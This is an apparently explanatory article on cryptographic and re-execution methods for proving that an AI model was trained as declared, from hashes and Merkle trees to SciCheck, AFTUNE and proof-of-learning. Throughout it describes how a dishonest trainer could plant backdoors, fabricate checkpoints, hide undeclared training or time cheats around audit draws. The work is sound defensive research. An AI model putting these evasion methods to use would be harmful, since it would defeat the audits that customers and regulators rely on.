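# Proving that an AI model was trained as declared: commitments, saved weights and zero-knowledge proofs

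## What has to be proved, to whom, and the basic tools

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the computation that sets them. A program feeds examples through the network, measures the error in each answer and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. When the run ends, the developer, here called the trainer, can state what data, code and settings went into it. Researchers call methods that let an outsider, the auditor, check such a statement proof of training, proof of learning or proof of training data. Papers often call the trainer the prover and the auditor the verifier.

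Checking how a model was trained is hard because the finished weights contain no record of how they were produced, and very different training runs can produce the same weights. A training log helps little, since the trainer writes it. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) study outsourced fine-tuning, in which a provider further trains an existing model on a customer's data. They point out that a delivered model and a plausible loss curve (a graph of the model's error over the course of training) do not establish that the provider followed the agreed procedure.

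### Who wants proof, and why a trainer might lie

Customers of fine-tuning services have the most ordinary reason to ask for proof. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine an education start-up that pays a firm to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on its own teaching material. The firm could add examples that spread misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that certain prompts trigger. It could also stop training early and keep the money it saved. Xia and colleagues list seven ways such a provider could cheat, including skipping steps, starting from a cheaper base model, changing the learning rate and rewriting the records afterwards.

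Regulators have a different problem, because some laws now depend on how much computation went into a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The European Commission's *Article 52* makes the provider responsible for notifying the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody reported, but it must first learn of the model.

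Providers calculate the compute figure themselves, and it covers more than the weight updates. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe a provider that generates 100 synthetic examples, keeps the best 10 and trains on those. If the examples are not publicly accessible, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, even though the 90 discarded examples leave no trace in the weights.

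In the United States, an executive order set a similar threshold of 10^26 operations until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes both regimes as relying on self-reporting by the trainer. Since August 2, 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power to request information, evaluate models and impose fines. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. These powers make lying riskier, but a provider's answer to a request is still its own statement, and evaluating the finished model does not measure how many operations were used to train it.

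States that are party to an agreement would face the same problem with higher stakes and less goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may be unwilling to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have inspection systems, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without one. They conclude that the technical means of checking must exist before negotiations begin. The rules could go well beyond a compute limit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers rules on whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks, and on what fraction of the training steps used reinforcement learning (training by reward).

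Scientists have recently joined the list. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes that machine-learning researchers prove what they trained on, because reviewers cannot afford to repeat large runs. A typical worry is that test questions got into the training data and inflated the score.

Shavit assumes a trainer who might gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. To deter such a trainer, a check only needs a high enough chance of catching a violation that breaking the rule isn't worth the risk. For a company with a reputation to lose, that chance may be well short of 100%. A government that expects little harm from being exposed is harder to deter.

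### One training step

Take a network with a single weight, 3, which answers any input with the input times the weight. The training example is the pair (2, 10), meaning that for input 2 the right answer is 10. The network answers 6, so it is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16. The gradient tells how the error changes as the weight changes. Here it is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8, if one drops a constant factor of 2. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. With a rate of 0.1,

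new weight = 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8

and the network now answers 7.6, which is closer to 10.

Anyone who has the old weight, the example and the learning rate can redo this sum and confirm the 3.8, but nobody can recover those inputs from the 3.8 alone, because other inputs give the same result. The example (1, 11) also turns 3 into 3.8, since (3 − 11) × 1 is −8 as well. So does a weight that started at 3.8 and was never trained. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that someone could fake a full-size model's training record in this last way, by declaring the final weights to be the starting weights.

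The order of the examples also matters. Training on (2, 10) and then on (1, 11) takes the weight from 3 to 3.8 and then to 4.52. In the opposite order, it goes from 3 to 3.8 and then to 4.28.

Real training uses a batch of many examples at each step and updates billions of weights at once. It also has a memory. The optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, keeps running averages of past gradients. Suppose it adds nine tenths of a stored value to each new gradient. With a stored value of 0, the step above still gives 3.8. With a stored value of −2, the combined gradient is −9.8 and the new weight is 3.98. Liu and Sharma therefore write a step as a function of three things, the weights θ, the optimizer state s and the batch d:

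(θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(θ_i, s_i, d_i)

A training run consists of the initial weights, the random seeds (starting values from which the program derives its "random" choices), the batches in their order, the code, settings such as the learning rate, and the optimizer state as it changes. Trainers save the full state at intervals as checkpoints. According to Xia and colleagues, a full state includes the optimizer's averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place reached in the data. The weights alone are not enough to resume the same computation. The checkpoints, code, settings, seeds and ordered data together make up the training transcript.

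### The claims inside "we followed the procedure"

A trainer who says it followed the declared procedure is making several claims. Each can be false while the others are true, as the one-weight network shows.

| Claim | How a trainer could break it | In the one-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer computed the declared steps correctly | Skip steps or use other settings | Declares a rate of 0.1, uses 0.05 and gets 3.4 |
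| It used the declared data | Swap in other examples | Trains on (1, 11) instead of (2, 10) and still gets 3.8 |
| It began from the declared start | Use a cheaper base model | Declares 3, starts from 2 and gets 3.2 |
| It added nothing before, between or after the declared steps | Train in secret on other data | Reaches 3 by private training, then presents 3 as a fresh random start |
| The released model is the result | Release or serve a different model | Ends at 3.8, releases 5 |

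Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth claim, because checking that each step is correct doesn't reveal what happened outside the declared steps. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, raises the case of a developer who first trains on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. Every declared step would pass inspection, so someone also has to examine the starting point. Gaps between steps have to be checked too. If the first declared step ends at 3.8 and the next begins at 4.5, both may be computed correctly, and only comparing the end of the first with the beginning of the second exposes the hidden update.

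Choi and colleagues divide the task differently, into faithfulness and uniqueness. A transcript is faithful if its checkpoints could have come from training on the declared data. It is unique if the trainer cannot find a second data set and a second chain of valid checkpoints that lead to the same final weights. The example (1, 11) fails uniqueness because its sum is right even though its history is false. Rerunning the sum cannot reveal the false history, so the protocol has to limit in advance which histories the trainer may claim.

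A customer who receives the weights can easily check the fifth claim, but checking is much harder for one who only sends queries to a server. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) observes that these users cannot tell whether they are getting the model they paid for or one that is cheaper to run.

Together, the five claims cover only the history of one declared run. They don't establish whether the trainer also carried out an undeclared run, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate goal, or whether the data was any good. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of a provider that commits to harmful data and then trains on it exactly as declared.

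### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Nearly every method for checking these claims starts by preventing the trainer from changing its account of the training later. The basic tool is the hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value, typically 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in serious use, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash or to recover an unpredictable input from its hash.

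A commitment fixes a piece of data without showing it. The trainer publishes a short value now and can later open it by revealing the data behind it. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be binding, so that the trainer cannot open it to different data, and hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the data.

A bare hash is binding but often fails to hide. If a trainer publishes the hash of its learning rate, and only a few hundred learning rates are plausible, an outsider can hash every one of them and look for the match. The remedy is to add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. Xia and colleagues draw a fresh 256-bit salt ω for each step record B and publish

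c = H(B ∥ ω)

where H is the hash function and ∥ means joining the two strings end to end. The outsider would now have to guess the salt along with the learning rate, and there are 2^256 possible salts. To open the commitment the trainer reveals both B and ω, and the auditor hashes them and compares.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes another construction, which computes the short value as a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. This construction suits some zero-knowledge proofs.

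One hash over a whole data set has a drawback: to open any of it, the trainer must reveal all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take eight items. The trainer hashes each one with its own salt, which gives h1 to h8. It hashes these in pairs to get four values, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes the two to get a single value, the root. It publishes only the root. To open item 3 later, it reveals the item, its salt and three further hashes: h4, h12 (the hash of h1 and h2) and h5678 (the value over the whole other half). The auditor then computes

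- h3 = H(item 3, salt 3)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compares the last value with the published root. Had the trainer altered item 3 in the meantime, h3 would differ, and so would every value above it. The other seven items stay hidden. The path grows by only one hash each time the number of items doubles, so a tree of 1,024 items needs 10 hashes and a tree of a million needs 20.

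The items can be any part of a training run. Srivastava and colleagues put checkpoints at the bottom of the tree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer publish a single hash before training starts, computed over the training specification and the Merkle roots of the data set and the initial weights.

A commitment prevents a trainer from later changing its account of the training, but the auditor still has to test whether that account is true. A trainer can commit to a false learning rate as easily as to the real one, and Xia and colleagues write that a valid hash alone does not certify execution.

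### An example run

In the example run, a trainer declares that it trained a model with 7 billion parameters (also called weights) from a random start, on a declared data set, in 100,000 steps. Each step takes 10 seconds on 24 chips, so the run lasts a million seconds, or 11.6 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the EU threshold.

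The trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. Each segment takes just under 17 minutes to compute. A checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight in the low precision used for most of the arithmetic, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages that the optimizer keeps. With 7 billion parameters, each checkpoint takes about 98 GB, and all the checkpoints of the run take about 98 TB. A Merkle root over them is still 32 bytes, and the path proving that any one checkpoint is included under that root takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes.

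A trainer that stops after 60,000 steps but bills for 100,000 saves 4.6 days on all 24 chips. A trainer that plants a backdoor may save no time and need to alter only a few steps, which makes the tampering much harder to find by checking a few segments.

Choi and colleagues reject having an auditor repeat the entire training run as a routine method, because a government that did this for every AI developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. The trainer would also have to hand over its data and model, and even an honest repetition can end in slightly different weights because of rounding differences between chips.

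The methods that require less computation fall into a few families. In the simplest, the trainer commits to the whole transcript and the auditor then reruns randomly chosen segments. In a variant described by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor reruns the training when a customer suspects foul play and searches for the first point at which the two computations differ. Shavit proposes having the chips' firmware occasionally save or hash pieces of the weights, so that the trainer must later account for each piece with a declared run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every step. Such a proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. To save work, a trainer can commit to every step and prove only a random sample. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a property of the finished model instead of proving the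 training run. The computation this requires does not grow with the number of steps, but the proof does not establish which steps produced the weights.

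## Committing to the run first and revealing parts on challenge

A trainer that must reveal only part of its transcript can cheat undetected if it knows in advance which part. Commit-and-challenge protocols therefore make the trainer commit to the whole transcript before anyone chooses what to examine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1999 system that spot-checked whether remote computers had done their work.

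### The steps in order

In the example run, the protocol would go as follows.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes commitments to its code, settings, random seed and initial weights, and to the data in the order in which it will use them.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. At regular intervals it puts the new checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, linked by hash to everything it has published before.
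3. Once the roots are public, a random draw that nobody could have foreseen picks some of the 1,000 segments.
4. For each chosen segment, the trainer reveals the checkpoints at both ends, the batches between them and the Merkle paths. The auditor hashes this material and compares the results with the published values.
5. The auditor runs the segment again from its starting checkpoint and sees whether it ends where the trainer said it did.

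The training code committed to in step 1 could itself contain data, such as a table of finished weights. Liu and Sharma therefore cap the code's length, so that in practice the information used in training has to come from the declared data.

For the linking of entries, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, give a simple formula, which they use to keep records for a market in training data:

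h_0 = C_0, and h_t = SHA-256(h_{t−1} ∥ entry_t)

Here C_0 is the commitment to the initial weights. Each entry holds the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's current test scores and a commitment to the new weights. Changing one entry changes every later hash. Xu and colleagues compute their data root over document identifiers, which fixes the text only if each identifier is a hash of its document. They also say that their checks establish that the record is intact, but not that the computation was correct.

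### Who supplies the time stamp and the random choice

A hash chain puts entries in order but does not date them. A trainer could invent a complete chain after the run, so somebody else has to receive each link during the run. In AFTUNE, the system of Jin and colleagues, the customer of a fine-tuning service receives the hashes directly. The customer then knows when they arrived, but a third party would have to take the customer's word for the dates. A public ledger removes this problem. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer post its roots to a shared ledger, and Xu and colleagues suggest a blockchain, although neither group has built that part. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware log a hash of the trainer's advance commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before anything the chip recorded later.

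The random choice must also come from outside the trainer's control. Jin and colleagues let the customer draw with its own private random numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the ledger's next block, which does not exist until the root is already public, and which anyone can look up afterwards. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol in which a committee re-runs the chosen segments and votes, mixes both sides' contributions into one seed:

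seed = H("audit" ∥ root of the final model ∥ root of the saved states ∥ random value drawn after posting)

The last ingredient is essential because, if the seed depended on the roots alone, the trainer could retry in private until the draw missed every faked segment. Changing one salt would change the root and therefore the draw. If 10 of the 1,000 segments were faked, a draw of 100 would miss all 10 about 35% of the time, so the trainer would need about three tries on average. Even with 300 segments drawn, it would need only about 36.

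### What fails in a different order

If the segments are drawn before the trainer commits to the checkpoint roots, the check is nearly worthless. The trainer can invent a starting checkpoint for each of the 100 chosen segments, correctly compute the 100 steps that follow, and fill the gaps with made-up checkpoints. Every segment the auditor reruns will pass, although the trainer has done only a tenth of the work.

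If the trainer commits to the initial weights only after training, it can choose weights that support a false account of the run. For example, Shavit describes a trainer that reports one long run as several short ones, claiming that the weights at the end of each run were a fresh random initialization for the next. He would prevent this by requiring the trainer to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known random generator, which the auditor can check. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so the trainer must instead commit to that base model early. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish the base model's hash before it agrees to any contract, so that it cannot prepare a doctored base model for a particular customer.

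The same rule applies to tests of the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test data, so that the trainer can't adjust the model to fit the test.

Committing to the data too late causes the most subtle problem, because the trainer can then work backwards from the weights to a false data set.

### Why the order of the data has to come first

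In the one-weight network, a trainer used the example (2, 10) and afterwards claimed to have used (1, 11). It could find the false example because it knew that the weight was 3 and had to reach 3.8. In a full-size model, a trainer with the same knowledge can craft examples, or rearrange real ones, so that their gradients move the weights where it wants. Shavit proposes making the trainer commit to its settings and batches before training, when it does not yet know which weights the run will pass through.

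Choi and colleagues go further and derive the random seed from the data themselves:

s = H(H(d_1) ∥ H(d_2) ∥ … ∥ H(d_a) ∥ r)

The d's are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer picks so that it can train on the same data more than once. Public generators turn the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. The last examples in that order can serve as the test set, which stops the trainer from choosing a convenient one. The auditor needs only r and the hashes of the examples to recompute the seed.

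Under this rule, replacing (2, 10) with (1, 11) changes the seed and therefore the starting weight. If the new starting weight is 1.7, training on (1, 11) leads to 2.63, so the trainer has no false history that ends at 3.8. The trainer can change the example again, but each change gives another unpredictable starting weight. With millions of examples, each change would also reshuffle the order in which they are used.

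Choi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this makes forgery hard. The units in a network's hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2567 such arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. A forger would therefore have to try an enormous number of seeds to land near one particular set of final weights. The argument fails for linear models, where every start can lead to the same answer, and for data that allow only one degenerate solution. It also assumes that nobody can craft training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values. They know of no such method, but they have not ruled one out.

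The seed also constrains only the declared data, so a trainer can still mix undeclared examples into the run. The auditor has to find those by rerunning segments.

Reinforcement learning does not fit this scheme. The trainer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts with a program or another model, and uses the scored attempts to update the weights. Nobody can list these attempts before the run, because they depend on weights that do not exist yet. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, along with methods that train several models against each other, and Shavit leaves the problem open. This matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their leading models.

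A partial answer is to treat the run as a series of data sets, each with its own seed. Choi and colleagues note that this works only if each set is too large for the trainer to search through its possible orders. Ten examples can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and the 32-bit number r allows 4.3 billion seeds, so a trainer could find a seed for almost any order it wanted. If the trainer writes each new set after seeing the current weights, it also regains some of the knowledge that the early commitment was meant to withhold.

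A trainer could still commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts. An auditor could then regenerate the attempts in a chosen segment. The auditor's machines would have to produce exactly the same text as the trainer's, since one different word can change everything after it.

### How many segments to check

Jin and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance that a random draw misses every false item. If k of N segments are false and the auditor checks n of them,

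P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the example run with 10 false segments and 100 checks, this is close to 0.9^10, or 35%. The auditor therefore catches at least one false segment 65% of the time.

| False segments out of 1,000 | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (the trainer stopped after 60,000 steps) | 99.4% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
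| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Time to re-run on 24 chips | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 3.5 days |

Ten checks are plenty to catch a trainer who charges for 100,000 steps but runs only 60,000. The number needed depends on the share of the run that is false, so it would be about the same for a run a hundred times as long with the same share false. But to have a 95% chance of catching a backdoor that fits into one segment, the auditor would have to check 950 segments, which means repeating almost the whole training run.

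Shorter segments help if the tampering covers many consecutive steps, but not if it fits into a single step. If the tampering covers 1,000 steps and there is a checkpoint every 100 steps, it fills 10 segments, and re-running a tenth of the run catches the trainer 65% of the time. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, it fills 100 segments, and the same amount of re-running almost always catches the trainer. However, this requires ten times the storage, and the 98 TB that the example run needs is already considerable.

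Jin and colleagues rely partly on deterrence, arguing that one detection permanently destroys trust. But a 10% chance of exposure may not stop someone who wants to plant a backdoor and does not expect to do business again.

### SciCheck: drawing segments while training continues

SciCheck, published in November 2026, avoids most of the storage by selecting the segments to check while the run is still under way. The scientist training the model experiments freely, then posts a blueprint to the ledger that fixes the data set, architecture, settings and procedure of one training run. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, they record the weights, the optimizer state and the state of the random image changes at the start, the batches used, and the weights at the end. After every epoch (one pass through the data), they post a single Merkle root over these records.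 The next block's hash then determines which segments the auditor will check. The scientist keeps the records for those segments and deletes the rest. The ledger retains every blueprint with its verdict, so scientists cannot hide failed attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, using particle-physics data, photographs of cats and dogs, and handwritten digits. In the main experiment of 1,620 runs, some trainers were honest, while others reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some training examples, or trained for only part of the run and invented records for the rest. They tested each kind of cheating at strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%, and the auditor re-ran 10 segments per run.

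SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted examples, because such tampering leaves traces in every segment. Invented records were harder to catch. When 10% of the run was invented, 31–47% of the cheats got through, depending on the network. This fell to 2–4% when 30% was invented and to zero at 50%. These results roughly agree with the formula, which gives upper limits of 35%, 3% and 0.1%. Detection was worst for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 runs passed the re-run check at the 10% level. In 21 of them, the draw missed the invented part. In the other, the draw included the segment where real training stopped, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the mismatch stayed within the tolerance. The system wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the image classifier and none of the others. Its F1 scores on the three networks were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976, where 1 is perfect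 and both missed cheats and false alarms lower the score.

SciCheck has a second layer, a statistical screen that compares the trainer's reported gradient statistics with those from the auditor's own training run. The screen can catch reversed gradients on its own once they exceed 14–18% of the total. It doesn't work against invented records, because a cheat can copy the statistics from genuine training. Given one invented run and one honest one, the best statistical detector picked out the invented run at most 56% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the image classifier, the re-run check alone scored slightly better than both layers together.

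The screen also accounts for nearly all of the computation. Re-running the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but with the auditor's own training run included, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model. An auditor who only wants to catch false segments would do better to skip the screen and re-run more segments. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that re-running 29 segments is enough to catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are invented.

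Deleting the unchosen checkpoints reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For the physics network with 300,000 parameters, storage fell from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. If the trainer in the example run posts a root after every 100 segments and a tenth of the segments are chosen for checking, it needs room for 100 checkpoints, or 9.8 TB, plus the segments it has kept so far, at about 126 GB each. Total storage peaks at around 21 TB instead of 98 TB.

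However, drawing segments during the run opens a loophole. If the trainer knows that the auditor will check exactly 10 segments, it can fabricate the rest of the run without risk once the tenth has been drawn. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding whether to check each segment separately, with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't predict future draws from past ones. They have not implemented this, and in their experiments they drew the segments at the start of each run rather than from a ledger. The cheats they simulated ignored the draws, so the detection rates apply only to those cheats and not to a trainer that watches the ledger.

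Two more weaknesses would matter in practice. A single altered segment went undetected 88–98.5% of the time. SciCheck as described also does not check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a trainer could commit to one run and deliver the model from another. Comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would close this gap with almost no extra computation.

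### AFTUNE: cutting the record by layers as well as steps

A segment of a large model may be too big for the machine that has to check it. AFTUNE is designed for a customer who pays for fine-tuning but may never see the weights, so the check has to happen on the provider's premises. The check runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter and that can attest to the customer which program it is running. On the test machine, this environment had 16 GB of memory, too little to train a model with billions of parameters.

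Jin and colleagues therefore divide the record into blocks by both layer and training step. Each layer of a neural network passes its results to the next, while gradients travel back the other way. One block might cover 4 layers over 8 steps. The provider saves the values that cross the block's edges at each step, and the weights and optimizer state at the first and last step. The environment can then recompute the block without the rest of the model. Neighboring blocks share edges, so the provider stores and hashes the data at each edge only once.

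The provider computes all these hashes itself. The reason to trust them is that each block's inputs are the outputs of its neighbors, and the chain leads back to two things the provider cannot change: the published hash of the base model and the customer's own data.

When Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) was fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, AFTUNE produced between 178.9 GB and 303.8 GB of records, depending on the block size, compared with 552.9 GB for a method that saves enough to check whole steps. AFTUNE slowed training by 11–28%, compared with 64% for the whole-step method, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the records took up 131.3–201.0 GB instead of 333.3 GB. These figures are for a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which keeps the two running averages assumed in the example run, the records for one Llama configuration grew from 146.2 GB to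 206.6 GB. Storage rises in proportion to the number of examples, so even at the lowest rate for Qwen3-14B, two million examples would take about 175 TB. The method is therefore practical for modest fine-tuning jobs, but training from scratch would require a great deal of storage.

The finer grid lets a customer concentrate its checks on the first layers, where poisoned data enter. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the Llama examples are poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks catches the provider 36% of the time, whereas checking 10% of the input blocks does so 98% of the time. Direct changes to the weights at a single step are much harder to find. If the provider alters a tenth of the weights this way, checking half of all blocks catches the change only 50% of the time with the larger blocks and 75% with smaller ones.

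Their claim that the existence of commitments "already proves that training occurred" is too strong, because a provider can hash invented numbers as easily as real ones. A verifier can detect the invented numbers only by recomputing a block.

Jin and colleagues also prefer to audit after training has finished, because a provider that can see when checks take place during the run may guess which blocks the customer favors and cheat on the others. This conflicts with SciCheck's way of saving storage, which requires drawing the segments to check during the run. The conflict largely disappears if public randomness selects every segment with the same fixed probability, since the provider then has no pattern to learn. But a customer who wants to concentrate on particular blocks has to keep its preferences secret until training ends, so the provider has to store everything until then.

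### Revealing material without handing it over

Opening a segment of the example run means showing a 98 GB checkpoint, which contains the entire model at that stage, along with the data for the next 100 steps. Few companies would give this to a regulator, let alone to a foreign government. Shavit's solution is a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral third party or both sides together would run it.

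The trainer first gives the auditor only hashes of its transcript, and perhaps a few figures such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints. The auditor uses these to choose segments, then gives the cluster the hashes for those segments, and the trainer gives it the underlying material. The cluster hashes the material, confirms that the hashes match the auditor's, re-runs the segments and reports only whether the trainer passed or failed. Once the transcript has passed, the auditor can use the same cluster to test whether the run complied with the rules, for instance by measuring the final model on an agreed benchmark or examining a random sample of the data. The trainer would need to inspect any program the auditor brings, since a poorly restricted one could leak secrets through its results.

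For 100 segments of the example run, the trainer would have to bring in nearly 13 TB of checkpoints and weights, and the cluster would need 24 similar chips for 28 hours. Similar chips are the harder requirement. Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of training chip, but says that maintaining them may be quite challenging. If a trainer uses rare or proprietary hardware, the auditor may be unable to obtain it. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could then repeat the disputed segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor picks one of the shorter stretches, and the trainer repeats the process on it until the remaining piece is small enough for the auditor to check.

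AFTUNE's trusted execution environment serves the same purpose inside a processor at the provider's site. It needs no neutral building, but both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defenses against tampering. A cloud customer may accept that more readily than a government whose rival owns the chips.

### How long a commitment has to hold

A commitment must stay binding for as long as anyone relies on it. A customer may finish its audit within weeks, while parties to a treaty might want to reopen a transcript after decades.

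A trainer that wants to change what an old hash commitment opens to must find different data with the same hash as the original. Finding any two inputs that share a hash is easier, but it helps only a trainer that prepared both versions before committing. An existing commitment can therefore stay secure even after people learn to find such pairs. Researchers found pairs for the hash function MD5 in 2004, but for many years afterwards nobody had a practical way to match an MD5 hash that was already public.

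Elliptic-curve commitments are binding only as long as nobody can work out how many times one point on the curve must be added to itself to reach another. A large quantum computer could do this with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, and a trainer with such a computer could open its old commitments to any data it liked. Known quantum attacks on hash functions are far weaker, and a 256-bit hash is long enough to withstand them. But an elliptic-curve commitment with a random term added can hide its data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, whereas a salted hash hides its data only until someone breaks the hash function.

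Quantum computers are no longer the only concern, because AI models can also help researchers find attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two found this way. One greatly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other applies to a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affects systems in use or concerns hash functions, but ledgers and hardware attestations also depend on signatures.

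A trainer can renew a commitment while the old scheme is still secure by hashing all the data with a newer function and publishing the new root next to the old one. Hashing only the old root would not help, because a trainer that later broke the old scheme could still substitute different data that produces the same old root. Renewal therefore requires the original data, so a trainer that has deleted its unchosen checkpoints can renew only the ones it kept.

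## Checking revealed segments by running them again

When an auditor re-runs a segment, the result rarely matches the recorded checkpoint exactly, even if the trainer was honest. Chips may add up the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of check for two purposes. The owner of a stolen model could prove that they had trained it, and a company that spreads a training run over many outside computers could check that each had done its share.

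The trainer logs the weights every k steps, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the architecture, optimizer and settings. It encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and time-stamps it so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.

The auditor first checks the initial weights. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. If the trainer claims a random start, the auditor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of weights in each layer with the distribution the declared method would produce. In the experiments, one image classifier failed this test after seven training steps on average and a larger one after a single step, when both were barely better than guessing. But the test shows only that the weights look random, so later protocols derive them from a seed.

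Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each epoch to check. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, whereas a record pieced together from two unrelated runs contains a jump. Jia and colleagues found that such a jump was far larger than any honest step, so checking the single largest move per epoch exposed it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. The trainer knows the largest-move rule in advance, so Jia and colleagues suggest adding some random checks.

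Finally, the auditor re-runs the chosen segments and accepts each one if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W is the recorded end of the segment, W′ is the end the auditor reached, d is a measure of distance and δ is the threshold. The usual distance is the Euclidean one: square the difference in each weight, add up the squares and take the root.

Jia and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They compared reproduction errors with the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. When they re-ran ResNet-20 one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the whole run from the same start, with the same batches in the same order, the error was 96%. Rounding differences had grown so much that two honest runs ended almost as far apart as independently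 trained models, so an auditor has to check a run in short segments.

Shorter segments reduce the computation needed to check each one, but require the trainer to store more checkpoints. Many trainers already save a checkpoint every epoch, and at that interval the error stayed well below the yardstick. But an auditor who re-runs one segment per epoch would then repeat the entire training run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, the same check takes a tenth of the computation used for training, while the trainer stores ten times as much.

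### Setting the threshold

Jia and colleagues require the threshold to lie between two measured quantities:

largest reproduction error < δ < distance between independent runs

An auditor who set the threshold below the lower limit would reject honest trainers, and one who set it above the upper limit would accept a model unrelated to the recorded one. Most of the very wide range in between is too lenient, because a short segment moves the weights much less than the distance between two independent models.

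In the one-weight network, suppose that independent runs end 5 apart and honest re-runs differ by 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 satisfies both conditions. Suppose also that a trainer declares a learning rate of 0.1 but uses 0.05, and records a step from 3 to 3.4. The auditor re-runs the step at the declared rate and gets 3.8. The difference of 0.4 is within the threshold, so the step passes even though the trainer made only half the declared update.

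Choi and colleagues use a stricter measure from later work on proof-of-learning, which divides the error by the distance the weights moved in the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖) / 2]

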